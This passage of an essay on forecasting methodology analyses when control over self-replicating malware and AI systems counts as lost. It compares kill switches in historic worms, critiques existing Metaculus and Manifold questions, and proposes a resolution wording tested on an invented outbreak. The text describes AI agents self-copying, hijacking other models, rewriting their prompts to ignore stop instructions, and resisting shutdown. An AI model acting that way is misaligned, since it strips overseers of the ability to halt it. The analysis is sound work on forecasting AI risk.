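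There may also be no clear moment when control ends. Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control can develop gradually, so that people are already heading for disaster before any damage appears. Under the outcome test, control is lost when the spread passes a threshold. For a self-copying AI system that stayed quiet for its first month, that could be weeks after the last easy opportunity to stop it.

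Still, the outcome test gives useful evidence about the other tests. If Microsoft, the FBI and the large network providers tried for three months to end an outbreak and failed, there was probably no acceptable way to end it. The strength of this evidence depends on who tried and how hard. A single company's failure is weak evidence, but the coalition against Conficker cut off most of the worm's command channel and still couldn't eradicate it, which is fairly good evidence that nobody could have done so easily. The outcome test is probably better for estimating whether anybody can stop the software than for defining control.

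### A stop in hostile or unknown hands

Read literally, "outside of anyone's control" excludes software that a criminal controls. Emotet was dangerous before January 2021 because its operators controlled it. They could decide which machines received ransomware, and they could have shut the whole botnet down.

Whether the operators' ability to stop their own malware counts as control depends on what a forecaster wants to know. For a question about runaway software, it counts, because the harm comes from people who chose to cause it, and police can arrest them or seize their servers. For a question about harm, it counts only if the operators would use it. If they refuse to use a kill switch, victims are no better off than if there were none, and may be worse off, since the operators can demand money for using it.

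Attackers can also take over a kill switch, as they would have if the attempt to hijack WannaCry's domain had succeeded. In Gruetzemacher's terms, the domain contained the worm without neutralising it. He warns that if people relax containment while the threat still exists, they are back where they started. He also accepts that an AI system may survive in a contained state, as long as it can't act freely. On that view, WannaCry was under control after 15:03, but only while the people who held the domain were honest and kept the server running.

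Mozi is the hardest case. Whoever sent the 2023 update had the private key, so somebody could probably have stopped the botnet at any time in the two years after its creators' arrest, but an observer in 2022 would have had no evidence of this. The sensible rule is to assume that nobody can stop the software until there is evidence that somebody can, and to accept that this conclusion may change later.

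With AI, the software itself might be able to stop the outbreak, which was not possible in any of the older cases. A self-copying model might call back its copies, for example by leaving a message for them to read. Chin and colleagues accept that an AI system can be in control if its behavior is sufficiently goal-directed. A model that met this condition would be in control of the outbreak, and people would have lost control of it in the clearest sense. The EU Code and the Singapore Consensus avoid counting the model by referring to humans. In the international report, "anyone" presumably means any person, and a forecasting question should make that explicit.

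### The tests applied to the cases

The table applies the four tests to cases from earlier sections, with the following rules:

- A stop means an end to new infections by the software as its creators released it. WannaCry's edited copies don't count.
- For the anyone test, a person or an organised group must be able to use the stop, at a cost well below the damage it prevents.
- For the known-means test, somebody in a position to use the means must know about it.
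- For the outcome test, the software must still be infecting machines 30 days after the first serious attempt to stop it.

"Kept" means that control was not lost.

Several entries are judgement calls, especially for Stuxnet, whose creators have never acknowledged it. Slammer is the only case that counts as lost in every column, and in two columns the loss lasted an hour or less. The creator test and the anyone test disagree most often. Outsiders could usually do something about the software, but these are famous cases that defenders studied closely, so they probably make outside help look more common than it is.

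| Case | Creator test | Anyone test | Known-means test | Outcome test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry before the registration | Kept: its creators could have registered the domain | Kept: anybody could have, for £8.50 | Lost, unless its creators knew what the check did | Too early to say |
| WannaCry after the registration | Lost: Hutchins held the domain | Kept, through the domain | Lost until early evening if nobody's accidental use counts, then kept | Probably lost: copies that couldn't reach the domain were still spreading a month later |
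| Morris worm | Lost on release | Kept: administrators cleared most sites in two days | Lost overnight, until Berkeley's first fix | Kept |
| Slammer | Lost on release | Lost for the ten minutes in which it spread | Lost for up to an hour, until operators knew which port to block | Lost: still infecting servers years later |
| Stuxnet | Partly lost in summer 2010, when defenders redirected its command servers | Probably kept: patches and antivirus software could stop it | Kept: first its creators and then antivirus companies knew one | Probably lost: it seems to have spread for months after its discovery |
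| Emotet | Lost in January 2021, when police took over its servers | Kept: police could stop it, and did | Kept: its operators knew one, and later the police did | Lost if the clock starts with EmoCrash, kept if it starts with the police operation |
| PlugX worm | Lost when the group gave up its server's address | Partly kept: Sekoia could delete copies that contacted it, but not those on unplugged USB sticks | Partly lost until Sekoia worked out the self-delete command | Probably lost: infected USB sticks could still bring it back |
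| Mozi | Unknown: kept if its creators sent the 2023 update freely | Kept, if whoever had the private key was willing to use it | Kept, though only the holder of the key could tell | Lost: it ran for two years after its creators' arrest |

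## Wording and resolving a question about lost control

Forecasters have estimated the probability of self-replicating AI and of developers shutting down an AI system. Either question could resolve Yes without anyone learning whether control had been lost, because neither depends on whether somebody could stop the system.

### Two questions already in use

Metaculus' *Will an AI system self-replicate on the open internet*, which went up by January 2025, is about an AI system spreading like a computer virus before 2030. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs*, a copy on a site where people bet mostly play money, reproduces the criteria. The question resolves Yes if credible sources report that a system built on a language model or something similar has replicated itself onto at least 50 devices. The fine print adds four conditions:

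- The system must replicate autonomously, without relying on "continued human control".
- Accidents and deliberate releases both count.
- At least one of the copies must have replicated in turn.
- At least 10 of the devices must have a different owner from the rest. If one company owns 41 of exactly 50 infected devices, the event doesn't count.

Under the question's fine print, a system doesn't count as out of control if it needs an intentional signal from a human operator to keep replicating after its release. The criteria contain nothing about a signal to stop.

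Suppose one AI worm quits unless its maker sends it a "continue" message every day, and another runs until its maker sends a "stop" message. Both makers can halt their worms within a day. The first worm never counts, however far it spreads, but the second counts once it reaches fifty devices. One reason to treat them differently is that arresting the maker would end only the first. But the rule covers only what happens when the maker does nothing, so an AI worm with WannaCry's domain check would also resolve the question Yes, even if a researcher halted its spread the same afternoon by registering the domain.

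AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, updated on 26 June 2026, still treated the question as open and gave it an 82% chance by January 2030. AI Digest draws on both Metaculus and Manifold and doesn't show which one supplied the figure. Manifold's version of the question also stood at 82% in April 2025, when 18 people had bet on it, so the figure may rest on very few forecasters. The 82% is a forecast of spread, while the same timeline gives a 67% chance that AI models replicate and survive in the wild by December 2029. The gap hints that forecasters expect some outbreaks to die out, but the evidence is weak because different people probably answered the two questions.

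Two reports from October 2026 show the kinds of cases a resolver may face. *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns* (Kovacs, 2026) covered Anthropic's experiments with household devices. That was a warning, so it doesn't count. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a malicious agent that looks for exposed language models, hijacks them and recruits other agents into a cryptocurrency-mining operation. This case is harder to judge, because an agent that takes over a model already running on a server may not have copied anything. The criteria don't define replication, so a resolver would have to decide whether 50 hijacked models count as 50 copies.

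The word "device" causes a similar problem. Anthropic's researchers split one model across 15 TV boxes, and at that rate 50 devices would hold only about three copies.

The question about shutting down an AI system comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) about events that would change their minds on AI risk, and wrote 75 questions based on their answers. One interviewee suggested conflicts that lead people to shut down an AI system. The resulting question resolves Yes if, by 2050, AI developers attempt to disable or destroy one of their own systems that cost at least $5 million, after it has shown "power-seeking" behaviour. The listed behaviours include hacking, taking control of a bank account and taking steps to propagate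 itself.

The criteria require only an attempt, so the question resolves Yes whether a developer switches off a misbehaving model within a minute or tries for a year and fails. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* shows that the published criteria kept the word "attempted", although the title of the public version, Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, suggests that the shutdown has to succeed. The Metaculus forecast was 70% from 12 people in October 2024, and Manifold's was 66% from eight people in May 2025. Neither figure measures how often the forecasters expected the attempt to work.

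McCaslin and colleagues also measured how informative each question was, meaning how much its answer would be expected to shift a forecaster's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The shutdown question came fourth of the 23 they compared, with 1.59% of the maximum possible score. I would guess it could have scored higher

 if it separated successful shutdowns from failed ones, because a success is reassuring about control and a failure is alarming, and the present wording mixes them. The highest score, 6.34%, went to a question that does cover the response. It requires AI systems to kill more than a million people and a panel of experts to find that the world's reaction has barely reduced the risk of a repeat. The million deaths probably account for most of that score.

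The word "disable" is also vague, since it could mean withdrawing a model from use or ending one run of it. Claude models hacked real systems in 2026, and Anthropic says its live monitors now block such behaviour. If ending one run is enough, a monitor's routine intervention might resolve a question that has a 2050 deadline.

### Who has to stop it, and whether they must have done so

The published questions rarely specify who must be unable to stop the malware. Manifold's *When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware against user intent?* depends on the wishes of the person whose hardware receives the copy. Manifold's *Will AI spread through malware before 2025?*, which resolved No, required a chain of three computers, each compromised against its owner's will by AI software on the one before. Palisade's chain of four machines was long enough, but the researchers had rented all four,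 so no owner objected. Both questions require the copying to be unwelcome, but it can count even if someone could have stopped it.

A question about a particular company can cover only the creators' ability to stop the software, but a question about harm is better worded to include anyone who can stop it. Counting only the creators works poorly when they are criminals or states, because people who release a worm on purpose seldom try to stop it, so whether they could would usually go untested. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that states carried out the recent major worm attacks and predicts that many others will try if AI makes worms easier to build.

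Somebody may also force the creators to act. The shutdown question covers this by counting developers who act "under compulsion by a regulatory authority". That clause would have settled the case in which Chinese police made Mozi's creators send the update.

The writer must then choose how much proof of a stop to require:

| Requirement | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
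| Somebody used the stop | It leaves dates, logs and a change in infections | Nobody may have bothered to try, as with PlugX for years |
| Somebody demonstrated it on test copies | It separates ability from willingness | A stop that works in a laboratory may reach few machines |
| A stop existed | It is closest to the ordinary meaning of "could" | Nobody can rule out a stop that nobody has found |

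Hutchins ran WannaCry with and without a connection to its kill-switch domain on 12 May 2017, and that test would meet the middle requirement. A used stop is the best choice for most questions because a resolver can settle it from records. A demonstrated stop is better when the question is about an abandoned worm or one that governments have been slow to act on.

### What counts as halted, and by when

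"Halted" needs to be defined by a threshold and a duration. One workable rule is that daily new infections stay under 5% of their peak for 14 days in a row. A threshold of zero would be too strict, because a few copies of almost any worm survive somewhere. A fixed threshold, such as 100 a day, would be much harder to meet in a large outbreak than in a small one.

If the threshold for a halt is a percentage of the peak, an inflated peak makes the halt easier to reach. Suppose a worm infects 1,000 machines on its worst day and the threshold is 5% of the peak, or 50. If curious people clicking on a link add 4,000 false hits to that day's count, the recorded peak becomes 5,000 and the threshold rises to 250. The worm could then still be infecting 200 machines a day and count as halted. The peak and the later counts should at least come from the same source, after it has corrected its known errors.

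A 14-day period includes two weekends, when office machines are off, and would have been long enough to detect KmsdBot's return after 48 hours. A longer period would detect more revivals but would keep the question open longer.

The rule also needs an exception for worms like Slammer, whose new infections collapsed because it had run out of machines to infect. Otherwise, the rule would count a complete failure to stop a worm as a success. The same exception should cover an AI system that became inactive by its own decision.

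A question about stopping something has three dates: the last day the event can begin, the end of the period for trying to stop it, and the last day for evidence. The replication question has only a date for the event. If a system copied itself to 50 devices in December 2029 and the news came out in March 2030, forecasters could argue over whether it counted. Such delays are realistic, as Anthropic began to uncover its January 2026 incident only in August.

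The time allowed for stopping the malware should depend on how fast it spreads. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows about a thousandfold in 30 days, so a month of failed attempts to stop it would be serious. A one-week limit would be harsh, because defenders may need that long to understand the malware.

### Altered versions and stops that can be undone

Hutchins stopped WannaCry if altered versions don't count, but if they do, the worm was still spreading years later. Leaving them out makes it easier to credit a particular intervention with stopping the worm, while counting them is closer to what victims experience.

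Excluding every altered version is unworkable for AI systems. If every copy rewrites its own prompt, each generation is an altered version, and an outbreak on a million devices could be counted as a million separate outbreaks. The question could reasonably include versions that the software has changed itself and exclude those that a person has edited and released again. Investigators could make this distinction for WannaCry because the edits looked like they had been made with a hex editor. The distinction may be harder to make when both people and the software write in plain English, so the wording needs a default for unclear cases.

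Many effective stops can be undone. The WannaCry stop depended on a server staying online, and Emotet came back within a year of the police operation. If reversible stops didn't count, we would have to say that control over WannaCry was never regained, which seems wrong given the hospitals that the stop spared. But counting every reversible stop would make an hour's interruption count as a halt. Requiring a stop to last the whole 14 days, and treating any later revival as a new outbreak, avoids both problems.

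### Evidence, and stoppers whom nobody can identify

Relying on "credible sources" to resolve a question is enough when the event is plain, but it fails when sources agree on the facts and disagree about how to describe them. The Metaculus question *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* required an attack that used language models "in some important way" before 30 September 2024. It resolved No, with the community at 35%. The phrase would be harder to apply today, because ChainDrop writes itself into the settings of Claude Code, and one could argue either way about whether that is an important use of a language model.

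Manifold's *Will an AI system be known to have resisted shutdown*, which also resolved No, has more careful rules for evidence. Its writer accepted an incident as known if the evidence was compelling on its own, or if relevant experts widely accepted it without public details, and set the bar at about 90% certainty. The description also gives examples, which prevent many disputes. A chatbot pleading to stay on wouldn't count, nor would a rumour on Twitter or a study designed to provoke resistance.

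Manifold's question about AI scams, from the same series as the replication question, has an exclusion worth copying. It requires the event to happen "in the wild" and rules out safety tests. The replication criteria rely on the ownership rule, which two universities could satisfy with a joint test on their own machines, 40 at one and 10 at the other. Only the words "open internet" in the title would keep that test from counting.

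If a question can't be resolved without judgement, its wording should specify who will judge. McCaslin and colleagues wrote one question to resolve on the stated confidence of the researcher Joe Carlsmith, with a panel as backup if he was unavailable. *AI safety forecasting questions* suggests a standing "resolution council" that gives its best estimate when no other source exists. A panel makes more questions resolvable, but forecasters then have to predict the panel's judgement as well as the events themselves.

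Sometimes nobody will know who stopped the software, as with Mozi. Annulling a question about creators in such cases would bias the forecasts. Police forces and companies publish press releases when they stop something, but criminals who recall their own worm usually keep quiet, so the annulled cases would mostly be ones where the creators stopped it. A fixed default is better, such as counting an unexplained stop as an outsider's. A question whose answer doesn't depend on who stopped the software is better still.

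### A model wording

The wording below makes these choices for a question about whether anyone can halt an AI outbreak in practice.

*Will a self-copying AI system still be spreading 30 days after the first public attempt to halt it?*

The question resolves Yes if conditions 1 to 3 are true of any outbreak, and otherwise No.

1. An AI system installs working copies of itself on at least 1,000 devices by day 30 (defined below), without the owners' consent, and at least one copy makes a further copy. The devices belong to at least 10 owners unconnected with each other or with the system's creators. "AI system" means software in which a language model or similar model chooses targets or works out attacks. A device counts if it runs any part of the system.
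2. Before 1 January 2030, the system's creators, a government body, or a company whose products or services the system uses publicly announces a measure meant to end new infections across the whole outbreak. The day of the first such announcement is day 0. Advice to owners about their own machines is not such a measure.
3. The outbreak does not halt in time. It halts if new infections stay below 5% of the highest daily count so far on 14 days in a row, the first of them no later than day 30.
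4. A halt counts whoever causes it, freely or under compulsion, and even if nobody knows who did. It does not count if the sources in condition 7 attribute it mainly to a shortage of devices left to infect or to the system's own decision to stop.
5. Copies that alter themselves or install a different model belong to the same outbreak. A copy that a person edits and releases again starts a new one. If nobody can tell which happened, the copies belong to the original outbreak.
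6. If new infections rise again after a 14-day halt, that is a new outbreak with its own day 0.
7. Daily counts come from national cybersecurity agencies and from security companies that publish their methods. If several publish counts, the question uses the median for each day. If nobody does, three people whom the question writer names before the question opens decide by majority.
8. Only evidence published by 31 March 2030 counts. A kill switch that somebody discovers later does not change the result.

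If we ignore the requirement that the software use AI, this wording gives sensible answers for the older worms. The answer for the original WannaCry is No, because new running copies all but disappeared after 12 May. The answer for Slammer is Yes, because new infections fell because it was running out of machines to infect, and servers were still catching it months later.

The wording has drawbacks. The time limit starts at the first attempt to stop a worm, so a worm that nobody tries to stop gives a No, as PlugX would have before 2023. Even a feeble first attempt starts the time limit, including for defenders who join later. A criminal's worm can also produce a Yes even if the criminal could call it off at any time. For that reason the title uses "still be spreading" instead of "out of control", and anyone who quotes the resulting probability should keep the title's wording.

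### One invented outbreak under three wordings

Suppose a small security firm sells an agent that tests clients' networks by breaking in and copying itself, using an open-weight model. On Monday 6 March 2028 a copy gets out through a set-up mistake. The national cybersecurity agency later publishes these estimates of new infections per day:

| Week beginning | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
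|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 20 | 60 | 180 | 500 | 1,200 | 2,000 | 1,700 |
| 13 March | 1,400 | 900 | 600 | 350 | 180 | 95 | 90 |
| 20 March | 240 | 220 | 190 | 170 | 150 | 110 | 105 |
| 27 March | 90 | 85 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 45 | 40 |
| 3 April | 50 | 45 | 35 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 15 |

On Friday 10 March the firm announces the accident and sends a stop instruction. Many copies stop, but some have rewritten their prompts and no longer check for the instruction. On 13 March cloud companies and network providers begin cutting off infected machines, and the agency credits them with most of the decline. On 20 April a researcher finds that the harness, which no copy had altered, quits if a certain web address answers. A programmer at the firm had added the check for testing and forgotten it, and the address had been for sale the whole time.

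*Will a self-copying AI system still be spreading at more than 5% of its peak rate 14 days after the people who released it first try to halt it?* The firm first tried to halt it on 10 March. New infections peaked at 2,000 a day, so the threshold is 100. There were 150 on 24 March, so the question resolves Yes under this wording.

*Will a self-copying AI system infect more than 1,000 devices before 1 April 2028 while nobody is able to stop it?* The total passed 1,000 on 10 March, when the firm's instruction was failing and no other measure existed. A resolver would probably settle this as Yes on 1 April. Three weeks later, the researcher's discovery showed that anyone could have stopped the outbreak by buying a domain name. The question sets no cutoff date for evidence, so the forecasters who said No have a good case for reopening the resolution.

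Under the model wording, with its dates adjusted, the question resolves No. Day 0 is 10 March. New infections fall below 100 on the weekend of 18 March but rise again on Monday, so that dip doesn't meet the 14-day rule. They then stay below 100 from 27 March, which is day 17, to 9 April. The result would also hold with a fair amount of error in the counts. If the agency found that it had counted every machine twice from 11 to 13 March, the highest day would be 10 March, with 1,200 new infections, and the threshold would fall to 60. The run would then begin on 1 April, day 22, provided the counts stayed low for a few more days.

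The agent had reached 80 devices by the end of 7 March. If those devices had the right mix of owners, that would have been enough for the Metaculus replication question to resolve Yes almost at once.

### Hindsight, late discoveries and unmeasured stops

Hindsight distorts a resolution when the resolver judges a past day by what people learned afterwards. After 20 April, it looks as though the invented firm could have ended its outbreak on the first morning, though nobody there knew that at the time. Arguments that make this mistake rely on a fact published after the day in question, and often use the phrase "could have". Asking what a well-informed person could have cited on that day usually exposes the mistake. The question about a million deaths partly guards against hindsight, because its panel has to judge the world's response within two years, by how much it reduces the risk over the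 next three, and so can't simply wait to see whether another disaster happens.

If a kill switch discovered after the deadline could put a question's resolution in doubt, the wording is at fault, and the writer can spot the problem before the question opens. The sign to look for is the word "able" or "can" in criteria that set a deadline for the event but none for the evidence. Defenders may already have known about the switch and kept it secret, as they did with EmoCrash.

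A claimed stop that nobody measured is the easiest to miss, because the announcement usually contains numbers. In such cases the numbers count what the defenders did, such as domains seized, packages removed or clean-up messages sent. Prosecutors in the Coreflood case published the data a resolver needs, which is the number of daily requests from infected machines, recorded on the same servers before and after the takeover. Without a count from before the stop, the resolver has no peak to compare with and should send the claim to the panel as unproven.
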